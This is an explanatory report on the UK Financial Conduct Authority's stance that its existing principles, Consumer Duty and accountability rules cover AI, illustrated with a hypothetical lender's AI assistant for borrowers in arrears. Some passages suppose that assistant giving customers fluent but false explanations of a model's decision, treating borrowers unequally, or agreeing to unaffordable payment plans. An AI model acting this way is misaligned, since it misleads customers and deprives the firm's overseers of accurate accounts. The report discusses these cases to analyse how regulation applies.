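# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's position that its existing rules cover AI

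## What the FCA has said about AI and its existing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave towards customers and markets, does not plan to write "extra regulations for AI". On its web page about AI, the FCA says it will rely on its existing frameworks, which it believes "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI".

That has been its answer, give or take some wording, since 2024. In 2022 it was still asking the question.

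### Principles, rules, guidance and examples

The FCA takes its powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Its main objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. It also has a secondary objective to help the UK economy grow and compete internationally, which it cites when explaining why it has not written new rules for AI. A firm needs FCA authorisation only for certain activities chosen by Parliament, such as advising on investments. Lawyers call the boundary around these activities the regulatory perimeter. A bank that runs a chatbot is inside the perimeter, but the company that built the underlying model usually is not.

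Many of the FCA's requirements are very broad. Its Principles for Businesses, a short list of binding duties, include duties to act with "due skill, care and diligence" and to keep adequate risk management systems. Neither mentions any technology. A detailed rule might instead require a lender to test its credit model for bias every six months and keep the results for five years (the FCA has no such rule). The lender would then know exactly what to do, but it could comply with a useless test, and the rule would not help with kinds of model that its drafters hadn't foreseen. Under principles-based regulation, firms work out for themselves what a broad standard means for their own systems, and may learn only later whether the FCA agrees.

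The FCA's Principles are binding rules, which its Handbook marks with an R after the provision's number. If a firm breaks one, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly or restrict its business. Guidance, marked G in the Handbook or issued separately as "finalised guidance", explains how the FCA interprets a rule. Departing from guidance does not in itself break a rule, but a firm that does so should be ready to justify it. A firm that follows guidance gets some protection, since the FCA's policy is not to punish conduct in line with it. Examples of good and poor practice have less formal standing than guidance. They describe what the FCA has seen firms do well or badly and create no new duties, though supervisors can still cite them and ask a firm why it does things differently. When the FCA offers examples on AI instead of writing AI rules, it is choosing the form with the least legal force.

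### From a question to a position

In October 2022 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm for banks and insurers published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (DP5/22). In the foreword, three officials, including Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, wrote that "one of the most significant questions" was whether clarifying the existing framework would be enough or AI needed a new approach. They asked which rules needed clarifying, which ones regulators could extend to cover AI better, and which got in the way of using it safely.

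The question was still open, but the regulators already leaned towards relying on existing rules. They described their approach as "largely limited to clarifying how the existing regulatory framework applies to AI" and filling any gaps, but warned that they might need to intervene further.

Most respondents supported the same approach, according to the FCA's later account of the replies, which the regulators had summarised in feedback statement FS2/23 in October 2023. They generally favoured regulation that applies the same standards whatever technology a firm uses, and saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. Their views deserve some weight, but not a lot. The regulators had invited responses from academics and civil society groups, but also from the firms that would have to comply with any new rules, and those firms had an obvious interest in the answer.

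The FCA made its fullest statement in April 2024, in its *AI Update*. According to the law firm BCLP's *Emerging Themes in Financial Regulation*, the government had asked key regulators to set out their approach to AI by the end of that month, and the FCA responded on 22 April. It described itself as "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused" ("technology-agnostic" here means the same as "technology-neutral"). Its central argument was that many of the risks people associate with AI are not unique to AI. This is plausible as far as it goes, since a lender could also discriminate unfairly with a spreadsheet.

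The FCA then listed the rules it thought relevant to each of the government's five principles for regulating AI across the economy. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) both appear more than once. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The SM&CR makes named executives answerable for defined parts of a firm.

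| Government principle | FCA rules and guidance listed | Other law listed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security, robustness | Principles 2 and 3 (care, risk management); systems and controls; operational resilience; outsourcing | None |
| Fairness | Consumer Duty; Principles 6 to 9; guidance on vulnerable customers | Data protection law; Equality Act 2010 |
| Transparency and explainability | Consumer Duty rules on good faith and customer understanding; Principle 7 (clear communication) | Data protection duties to tell people about automated decisions |
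| Accountability and governance | Principle 3; systems and controls; SM&CR; yearly board review under the Consumer Duty | None |
| Contestability and redress | Complaints rules; access to the Financial Ombudsman Service and the compensation scheme | Data protection rights over automated decisions |

The FCA's existing rules cover some AI issues much more strongly than others. Redress is one of the stronger areas, because a customer refused a loan by an AI system can complain to the lender and, if the reply is unsatisfactory, take the case free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. The FCA said explicitly that a firm using AI stays responsible for complying with its rules.

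The FCA's existing rules are weak on AI transparency. The FCA has acknowledged that its framework "does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems". The framework does include duties about the information firms give customers, but an insurer could meet those with a clear policy document and still not know why its model quoted one customer twice the price of another. Data protection law comes closer to addressing this, since it can require meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision.

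Some of the rules in the table depend on other regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office, not the FCA, enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission is responsible for the discrimination provisions of the Equality Act. These laws can also change without any action by the FCA. For example, the FCA cited people's right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, but Parliament loosened the restrictions on such decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

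In 2024 the FCA wrote that it "may actively consider future regulatory adaptations if needed". Rusu went a little further in her foreword, writing that regulation "will have to adapt as well" and that complex models might call for more testing, validation and explainability.

That reservation was less prominent in 2025. In January the FCA wrote to the Prime Minister about growth, and its AI page now refers readers to the letter for its work on AI in that context. The FCA published the page in September and deliberately included little that was new. Lawyers read it as a warning as much as a reassurance. In Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*, Jonathan Cavill, a partner at the law firm, called it "far from a benign reminder" and said firms should already be working out how AI affects their controls, because the FCA would not issue a later rulebook to explain this. Rusu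 likewise told MPs on the Treasury Committee that autumn that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025).

### The FCA's reasons

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Financial Times Global Banking Summit on 3 December 2025 that the FCA had decided not to write rules for AI because the technology changes so fast. Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI's frontier was "moving every three to six months". A detailed rule could be out of date before firms had finished implementing it. He pointed to the European Union, which was pausing parts of its AI Act, as a warning.

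The European example supports his argument less than it seems to. A main reason the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 was that the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. That is a real drawback of detailed regulation, but a different one from rules becoming outdated. The speed of change in AI is mostly an argument against rules that specify a technique. A requirement to record which model made a decision, for example, would probably still apply after several generations of models.

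A second reason, given in the *AI Update*, is that the FCA cares more about what happens to customers and markets than about the tools a firm uses. It argued that standards framed as outcomes adapt more easily to new technology than prescriptive rules do, so they protect consumers from unforeseen harms and spare firms requirements "designed for a different situation". The FCA must also by law consider whether any burden it imposes is proportionate to the expected benefit.

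The FCA's third reason is growth. It calls its approach "the best way to support UK growth and competitiveness", and Rathi told the summit that Britain could hardly fix its weak productivity without adopting new technology quickly. The first two reasons concern whether AI-specific rules would work, while this one concerns how much they would hold back growth. Parliament has told the FCA to consider growth, so the argument is a legitimate one for it to make. But the argument would be just as strong if the existing rules had gaps, so it gives no evidence that they are adequate.

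### What Rathi promised firms

Rathi also told the bankers that the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". Starling Insights reported that he wanted a "different relationship between regulator and regulated". According to BCLP, the FCA would step in for "egregious failures that are not dealt with".

Taken literally, that phrase covers only serious failures that a firm has left uncorrected. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns away a group of good applicants. If the lender notices, fixes the model and compensates them, FCA action would seem unlikely. If it notices and keeps using the model unchanged, it is the sort of firm Rathi was reserving action for. However, he did not define "egregious", and a remark at a conference does not amend the Handbook, so the lender would have the same duties as before. Its customers could still go to the Ombudsman whether or not the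 FCA acted.

Firms working under broad principles need some assurance of this kind because they cannot be sure in advance that the FCA will interpret the principles as they do. But the assurance probably has a drawback. Firms learn what a broad duty means in practice partly from published enforcement cases, and they will have fewer to learn from if the FCA brings fewer cases about AI.

### 2026: "no new rules", and some detailed ones

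Rusu (2026) stated the position most bluntly on 21 April in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, when she said "on AI policy: no new rules". Instead, she promised examples of good and poor practice later in the year. But she also said that AI "demands a fundamentally new approach". The two statements are consistent only if the new approach concerns how the FCA deals with firms, which was the subject of most of the speech. She announced an expansion of the AI Lab, which gives firms computing power, artificial data and access to FCA staff while they develop a system. She also named the next firms to join AI Live Testing, a scheme for trying out AI systems under FCA oversight, including Barclays, UBS and Experian.

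Two months later, Rathi (2026) put it differently in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech to a technology industry conference on 24 June. He expected the FCA to keep writing detailed rules for some things, but said that elsewhere "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". He did not specify the areas, and he may not have meant rules about AI at all. FIN's *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI*, a trade news article, interprets the speech as leaving the earlier stance in place. That seems right, since Rathi announced no AI rule and repeated the promise of practice examples. Still, his position was more guarded than "no new rules" and closer to the one the FCA took in 2024.

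Rathi's speech also covered what the FCA would do where rules fail. He spoke of "stewardship, as well as supervision", and of acting before legislation catches up. As a precedent, he cited buy-now-pay-later credit, which took about six years to come inside the regulatory perimeter, and said the FCA had not waited that long to intervene. He also expected the FCA to use its competition and other system-wide powers more often and as a matter of routine. None of this requires an AI rule, but it could still affect firms.

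BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that the Treasury Committee wanted detailed guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026. The FCA's *Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance, however, advised against any "rush to write rules".

On 19 October 2026, Rusu (2026) discussed AI tools outside the FCA's reach in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. People increasingly ask general-purpose chatbots what to do with their money, but they have none of the protections of regulated advice if the answer is bad. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said that four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help them invest, and that only 40% of people using it for advice realised they had no recourse if things went wrong. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026)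 instead gives 40% as the share of young investors who wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots. These may be two separate findings or one that was misreported, but either way many users misunderstand their position.

Rusu's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit", and she called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA can ask providers outside the perimeter for these disclaimers but cannot use its Handbook to require them.

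She also criticised regulated firms. Grice reported that some were building tools that met no defined need, shut out vulnerable customers or could not do what the firm said they could. The FCA published the promised examples the same day in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on supervisory work, contact with industry and the AI Lab. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA also said that day it planned to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision and to intervene sooner when it spots a problem.

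## How the Principles and the Consumer Duty apply to AI

Four of the Principles for Businesses matter most when a firm uses AI with its customers. The firm must act with care (Principle 2), manage and control its affairs responsibly (Principle 3), pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly (Principle 6), and communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading (Principle 7). A bank that launched a chatbot without testing it would probably breach Principle 2, even if the chatbot had not yet given a wrong answer.

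For retail customers, Principle 12 replaces Principles 6 and 7. It sums up the Consumer Duty by requiring a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Principles 2 and 3 still apply, and 6 and 7 continue to protect customers outside the Duty, such as large companies. Principle 12 is stricter because a firm can pay "due regard" to its customers' interests and still serve them badly. It does not guarantee a good outcome, though. A firm is judged against what a prudent firm would do with the same product and a proper understanding of its customers, so a single bad answer from a chatbot would not automatically breach the Principle.

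The FCA says in its Handbook that retail customers need this level of protection because they tend to have little bargaining power, are prone to cognitive biases, may lack experience and often know less than the firm does. AI could widen this gap in knowledge, since a firm may have a model that predicts how a customer will behave while the customer knows nothing about the model.

### The structure of the Duty

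Three cross-cutting rules apply to everything a firm does for retail customers under the Duty. The firm must:

- act in good faith towards them;
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm;
- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* defines good faith as honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting consistently with customers' reasonable expectations. Its examples of bad faith include inappropriately seeking to manipulate or exploit customers. That seems to cover AI tools that enable "exploitative personalisation", a risk the consumer group Which? warned of in its *Response to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) review*. A clear case would be a lender that used a model to pick out the borrowers most likely to accept a poor deal, then offered it to them.

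Foreseeable harm is harder to define. Davis, Maclean and colleagues noted in *FCA Board Focuses on AI* that the FCA's board had asked how one could "foresee harm" where AI is involved. The rule covers harm that a firm ought to have foreseen as well as harm it did foresee. That must now include chatbots inventing facts, a problem well known in the industry. It is less clear that a firm ought to foresee an odd pattern in a model's decisions that nobody has yet looked for.

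The Duty then sets more detailed rules for four outcomes:

- **Products and services:** the firm designs them to meet the needs of a defined group of customers, and sells them to that group.
- **Price and value:** the price is reasonable compared with the benefits.
- **Consumer understanding:** communications equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions.
- **Consumer support:** the help on offer meets customers' needs, without unreasonable barriers.

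Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and act on what they find. According to RegAlert's *PS22/9*, the Duty applied from 31 July 2023 to products still on sale and from 31 July 2024 to those closed to new customers.

### An illustration: an AI assistant for borrowers in arrears

Suppose a lender uses an AI assistant to answer customers who have fallen behind on their personal loans. The assistant explains their options, sets up payment plans within limits and can pass a conversation to a member of staff. The example is realistic, since PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists debt resolution among the uses firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025. The Duty prescribes no particular tests for such a system, so the following is one reasonable reading of it.

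Under the products and services outcome, the lender has to start with who will use the assistant. Many people in arrears have lost a job, fallen ill or been through a divorce, and the FCA counts a poor ability to withstand financial shocks as a cause of vulnerability in itself. The lender should therefore test the assistant on hard cases before launch, such as a customer who mentions in passing that her late husband used to handle the bills, or one in Breathing Space, a statutory scheme that pauses most interest, fees and enforcement for 60 days. The lender should record the cases, the failures and its reasons for going ahead. If the assistant keeps mishandling bereaved customers, the lender should send them to staff until it has fixed the problem.

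Price and value still matter when customers use an assistant for free, because the FCA's consumer credit rules limit arrears charges to what the lender needs to cover its reasonable costs. If the assistant cuts the cost of handling a missed payment from £15 in staff time to £2, the lender will struggle to defend a £15 charge. It should redo the calculation, keep a record of it and refund any excess. It should also check the total cost of the payment plans, because a plan with lower monthly payments can add a lot of interest.

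The consumer understanding requirements are the most awkward to meet with AI. The Duty requires firms to test communications before sending them, where appropriate, and a lender can easily do that with a standard arrears letter. An AI assistant writes something new each time, so the lender has to test a large sample of conversations instead, then keep sampling after launch and after every change of model. The lender should check that the answers are accurate, and also ask some customers what they think they have agreed to: how much they will pay, whether interest is still building up and what will happen to their credit record. It should keep the transcripts and note which version of the model produced them.

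Good consumer support depends mainly on how easily a customer can reach a person. A customer who types "I can't cope" three times and gets the same menu each time faces an unreasonable barrier. The lender could track how long people wait for staff, how many give up, and how many payment plans fail within six months. It should check these figures separately for vulnerable customers, since the overall average can hide poor results for them.

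AI can also help firms identify vulnerable customers. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* reports that firms' use of AI to review call recordings for signs of vulnerability has been cited as good practice. But identifying vulnerability is only useful if the firm then acts on it. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reported that many firms that were asked how they adapted products for vulnerable customers told the FCA how they identified them instead. If the lender's assistant flags a customer as recently bereaved and then sends her the usual demand for payment, the flag is mainly evidence that the lender knew about her bereavement.

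Finally, the lender must put right any foreseeable harm it has caused, without waiting for complaints. If the assistant wrongly told 300 customers that a payment plan would not affect their credit record, the lender has to find all 300 and compensate them where appropriate, so it will need good records. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* recommends a Consumer Duty "evidence pack" showing how the firm considered customer outcomes at design and deployment, and how it finds and corrects poor ones. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends testing AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm. Both are law firms' advice on how to show compliance, and the Duty itself does not list such documents. A named executive will also have to answer for the assistant under the SM&CR.

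### The mortgage industry's question, December 2025

The FCA used this reasoning when it replied to the mortgage industry in FS25/6, the feedback statement to its Mortgage Rule Review. Tuahene (2025) reported in *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks* that some respondents wanted defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice. They worried AI would make errors, invent facts or leave things out. Others thought borrowers would skim its recommendations without understanding them, or that it would exclude some older people. The FCA replied that the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR could already handle the risks.

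The FCA has a good answer to some of these points. It holds the firm accountable for advice, whether the advice came from a person or a model, which addresses respondents' worry about how to hold the technology accountable. Existing rules also require mortgage advice to be suitable, so an unsuitable recommendation from either is a breach. The Duty's rules on understanding and support cover borrowers who are confused or excluded, at least in principle.

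The FCA's position is weaker on disclosure. Respondents wanted firms to say clearly how they use AI in giving advice, and no FCA rule specifically requires that. Good faith includes "open dealing", which might be enough, but without defined standards two firms could reasonably disagree about what it requires.

The FCA also reported a "strong consensus" that AI should improve mortgage advice and not replace advisers. Existing rules are fairly easy to apply when a human adviser checks every recommendation, but they would be much harder to apply if a borrower took advice from an AI system that nobody checked.

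In the same statement, the FCA said it would explore changes to its mortgage disclosure rules, partly to allow smoother digital services, and cited the Consumer Duty as one reason. If it loosens those detailed rules, borrowers will depend more on the Duty for protection.

### The consumer examples of October 2026

The FCA said in June 2026 that its practice examples would cover topics such as how firms test models, monitor outcomes, treat vulnerable customers fairly and explain AI-driven decisions. The Mills Review left the Consumer Duty unchanged the following month, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), but the law firm expected the FCA to clarify how the Duty applies to autonomous AI. The examples that followed in October therefore clarify the Duty without adding to it.

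LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers as one of the paper's three areas. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples address how firms test results across different groups of customers. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy, so the invented lender would have to compare how its assistant treats different groups even if a supplier had built the assistant and vouched for it.

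The faults that the FCA criticised that day also correspond to requirements of the Duty. A tool that meets no defined need fails the products and services outcome, and one that shuts out vulnerable customers fails the consumer support outcome. If a firm overstates what its tool can do, customers cannot make informed decisions about using it, and the firm may not be acting in good faith.

In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone highlighted the FCA paper's emphasis on controls where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. By that standard, the lender's assistant needs tighter controls when it sets up payment plans than when it gives branch opening hours.

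### Bias that shows only in aggregate

Suppose 4,000 borrowers use the assistant, half of whom write fluent English. The assistant offers a payment plan to 90% of the fluent writers and 70% of the others, though their finances are similar. At the 90% rate, 400 more people would have received an offer. Each of those 400 conversations might look polite and sensible on its own. The borrowers don't know what other people were offered, so they have little reason to complain, and the Ombudsman would see any complaints one at a time.

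The FCA addresses discrimination through the monitoring rule, which requires the lender, who has the data, to check whether some groups do worse. Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the FCA's approach as including discrimination within the Duty. This approach is good in principle, and arguably better than a one-off bias test, because the obligation continues after launch.

When the FCA looked at how firms monitor outcomes for vulnerable customers, most could not show that they did it effectively and acted on the results, according to Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers*. AI probably makes this monitoring harder. In a survey covered by Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*, about a third of financial services leaders were unsure how to test AI on scenarios involving vulnerable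 customers or how to prevent bias.

Small firms may also have too few customers to detect bias. A lender with 40 borrowers in arrears, 20 in each group, would see 18 offers in one group and 14 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains that the FCA lets smaller firms use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. That is fair to small firms, but no choice of indicators will reveal a bias when there are too few borrowers to show it. To detect it, someone would have to pool data from many lenders using the same model.

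The Equality Act 2010 fills part of the gap by prohibiting indirect discrimination, even when it is unintended. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, at a particular disadvantage and the firm cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Fluency is not a protected characteristic, but it is related to national origin, which the Act covers as part of race. The Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. It does not protect people just because they are poor or recently bereaved, but the Duty can. The Duty does not require equal results for everyone, and a lender may still charge riskier borrowers more.

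Lenders often don't know their customers' ethnicity, which makes these comparisons difficult. Data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity and health but allows some use for monitoring equality, subject to conditions. A lender could also use rough substitutes, such as the ethnic make-up of a postcode, but the results would be less reliable.

### Decisions that the firm cannot explain

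Suppose the assistant refuses a borrower a payment plan because a complex model has scored her as unlikely to keep to it, and she asks why. The Duty requires the lender to communicate clearly and help her pursue her financial objectives. One can argue that this includes explaining the refusal, since she can't do much about it without knowing the reason. But that is a lot to infer from a broad rule, and the FCA has acknowledged that its framework doesn't specifically address explainability. In *FCA Approach to AI*, the law firm Herrington Carmichael advises firms to make AI decisions explainable and give customers a way to contest them. This is sensible advice, but it goes beyond what the Duty explicitly requires.

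Data protection law gives customers further protection. Even after the 2025 changes, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means must tell them about it, let them give their side, and let them contest it and have a person intervene. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Approving whatever score appears on the screen should not count as meaningful involvement, though firms will be tempted to claim that it does. A reviewer who sees only the score also cannot explain it.

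The assistant may make things worse, because if the customer presses it, it can produce a fluent explanation unrelated to how the model reached its score. The lender could avoid this by having the assistant handle only the conversation and using a simple written rule, such as income minus essential spending, to decide who gets a plan. The Duty does not require this design, but it would make the lender's other obligations much easier to meet.

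### No right to sue for breach of the Duty

The Financial Services and Markets Act lets private individuals sue over losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, but the FCA excluded the Principles and the Consumer Duty from this right. When it made the Duty in 2022, it decided against a private right of action but said it would keep the question under review. Firms had reasonably feared many lawsuits over broadly worded rules.

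The missing right may make little practical difference to the borrower in the example. She can still go to the Ombudsman, who decides what is fair and reasonable and can take the Duty into account. She can also sue under equality or data protection law, or under the FCA's more specific consumer credit rules, which require lenders to show forbearance to customers in arrears.

Consumers' inability to sue for breach of the Duty matters more when many people each suffer a small harm, for example from a biased pricing model that breaks the Duty but no more specific rule. Few of them would know they had anything to complain about. The FCA can order an individual firm to pay redress, but by law it can set up an industry-wide redress scheme only for losses that consumers could have sued over. The lack of a right to sue may therefore limit its use of these schemes too.

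## How accountability, outsourcing and resilience rules apply to AI

The Consumer Duty binds the lender as a firm, and the SM&CR also makes some of the lender's executives personally accountable. If the AI assistant misleads hundreds of borrowers, the FCA may be able to fine both the lender and the manager in charge of the assistant.

### How a senior manager becomes liable

The process starts long before anything goes wrong. A firm under the SM&CR gives each senior manager a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the part of the business they run, and sends it to the regulator. If something later fails, the FCA can act against a senior manager by showing that:

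1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the breach happened in an area that the manager was responsible for at the time;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The FCA has to prove all three, so if the assistant causes a breach, the lender is liable but the manager may not be. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that would have made senior bankers prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect.

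The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second route, a code of conduct that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. The FCA can enforce the code without first proving a breach by the firm. The code also says that managers may delegate only to an "appropriate person", whose work they must oversee. An AI system is not a person, so a head of collections who lets the assistant set up payment plans has not delegated responsibility for them.

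The closest precedent, which did not involve AI, is TSB's move of its customers to a new IT system run by a sister company in 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank kept reassessing whether the supplier could do the job or got enough assurance that it was ready. A manager who buys a model from an outside AI company will usually find such assurance harder to get than he would have.

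### Which managers and which firms

The SM&CR has no specific role responsible for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK financial services* lists this among the main uncertainties for firms. At banks and other large firms, the chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for the controls on it. The PRA also expects many banks to name a senior manager for model risk. Responsibility for AI can also come with an existing job. In FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, for example, a finance chief answers for the reliability of regulatory reports even if AI helped to produce them.

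Operations runs the lender's assistant, collections uses it and risk checks it, so several managers could be responsible for it. If it starts agreeing to payment plans that borrowers can't afford, each manager might assume that another was watching. The lender should therefore write down who approves changes to the assistant and who can switch it off.

In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in November 2024, 84% of the 118 firms said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But according to a media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), the FCA found "unclear accountability" and weak oversight in its October 2026 paper. Both findings could be true, since a firm can name someone as accountable without giving them the information and authority to do the job.

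The SM&CR and the operational resilience rules also cover different firms:

| Type of company | SM&CR | Operational resilience rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, with a senior manager for every activity | Yes |
| Large non-bank lender | Yes, with a senior manager for every activity | Yes |
| Smaller non-bank lender | Yes, with fewer set roles | No |
| Payment or e-money firm | No | Yes |
| AI model supplier outside the perimeter | No | No |

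The omission of payment firms is awkward because making payments is one of the most obvious uses for an AI agent. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The part about senior managers has much less force at a payment firm.

A bill introduced in Parliament in May 2026 would take the Certification Regime out of statute and repeal detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Under the Certification Regime, firms check each year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. These staff include people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, but the regime has no equivalent category for people who approve a customer chatbot. The government wants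 regulators to replace the statutory regime with more flexible rules of their own, which would give the FCA a chance to add such a category.

### Reasonable steps when the model changes every week

Sheldon Mills, who was leading the FCA's AI review, asked on 28 January what "reasonable steps" under the SM&CR would look like when a model updates weekly, contains parts the firm doesn't control or behaves differently as new data arrives (Mills, 2026, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*). He said AI challenged three assumptions behind the FCA's frameworks: that systems change occasionally, that models behave predictably and that responsibility sits clearly within the firm.

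He did not answer his own question. That July his review left both the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman. The industry body TheCityUK had told the review that its members wanted clarity on the SM&CR where supply chains are complex and include unregulated technology providers. Some wanted worked scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a problem. The October paper does not seem to have settled the matter. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, said it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

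The existing standard does suggest an answer, though. A senior manager can't personally study each new version of a model, but can make sure the firm has a sound process for accepting changes. For the lender's assistant, that might mean:

- a contract that requires notice of changes and lets the lender stay on the old version for a while;
- a fixed set of test conversations to run on every new version;
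- a trial with a small share of customers before everyone gets it;
- daily checks on errors and complaints, with a limit at which staff take over.

The tests have to be large enough to find a problem. Suppose the old version makes a serious mistake in 1% of conversations and the new one in 3%. With 200 test conversations, the lender would expect about two mistakes from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000, it would expect about 20 and 60, and would be very unlikely to miss the difference. A manager who relied on the smaller test could document every weekly approval and still be unlikely to notice that serious mistakes had tripled.

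Some suppliers will not give notice or keep old versions running. The lender could partly compensate by testing every day, but at some point the reasonable step is to stop using that model for payment plans. Mills warned that harm from AI can spread "in hours, not months", so a risk committee that meets once a quarter will not be enough by itself.

According to HCR Law, some have argued that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, and the FCA replies that managers should understand a system they knowingly deploy. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms attributed their partial understanding mainly to models bought from suppliers.

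The FCA's view is reasonable if understanding means knowing what a system is for, where it tends to fail and how to stop it, but not if it means knowing why a large language model chose each word, which even the model's developers can't fully explain. *AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, uses the first, more practical meaning. It says the FCA will not accept that "the black box made the decision", and that firms need people who can understand and challenge what the AI produces, and procedures for overriding it.

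The Bank of England's *FS2/23* reports that respondents to the regulators' 2022 discussion paper considered the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) sufficient for AI. But the discussion paper came out a month before ChatGPT, so the responses are little evidence that the regime is sufficient for models that change every week.

### Responsibility for bought-in AI

The outsourcing rules are mostly in chapter 8 of the systems and controls part of the FCA Handbook, as Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* explains. A firm that outsources a critical or important function remains "fully responsible" for its obligations. It must check that the supplier is competent, supervise the work, keep enough expertise to do so, and be able to end the contract without harming its service to customers. The firm, its auditors and the FCA must also have access to the supplier's relevant data and premises.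 Banks and investment firms must follow these rules, but parts of the chapter are only guidance for some other firms.

These conditions suit a call centre better than a general-purpose model. The lender could visit a call centre, listen to calls and ask for a different script. A large AI company may offer only standard terms and will not rewrite its model for one lender, so the lender would have to rely on its own tests, outside audits and the ability to end the contract.

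It can also be unclear whether buying AI counts as outsourcing, which covers work that a firm would otherwise do itself. An AI assistant that negotiates with borrowers in arrears almost certainly counts, because the lender's staff used to do that work. A fraud-detection model that comes as a feature of standard software might not. The firm would still be responsible for its fraud controls under its general duties, but the detailed outsourcing conditions on contracts and access might not apply.

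The FCA has closed part of this gap in its reporting rules. According to A-Team Insight, its policy statement PS26/2 extends oversight beyond outsourcing to the wider network of suppliers a firm's services depend on. In *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties*, Forvis Mazars expects many firms to need better records of both suppliers and incidents. The FCA will learn from firms' reports which suppliers they depend on, and it needs this information to judge whether too many rely on the same one.

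Even before the latest models, the share of firms' AI uses that came from third parties rose from 17% in 2022 to a third in the 2024 survey. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October 2026 paper.

### An outage at the model supplier

The operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it will allow and must include a time limit. The firm must then map the people, technology and suppliers behind the service, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within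 their tolerances.

Suppose the lender is large enough for these rules to apply, and an outside company supplies the model behind its assistant. The important business service is help for borrowers in arrears, whether from the assistant or from staff. The lender decides that everyone who gets in touch must receive help within two working days.

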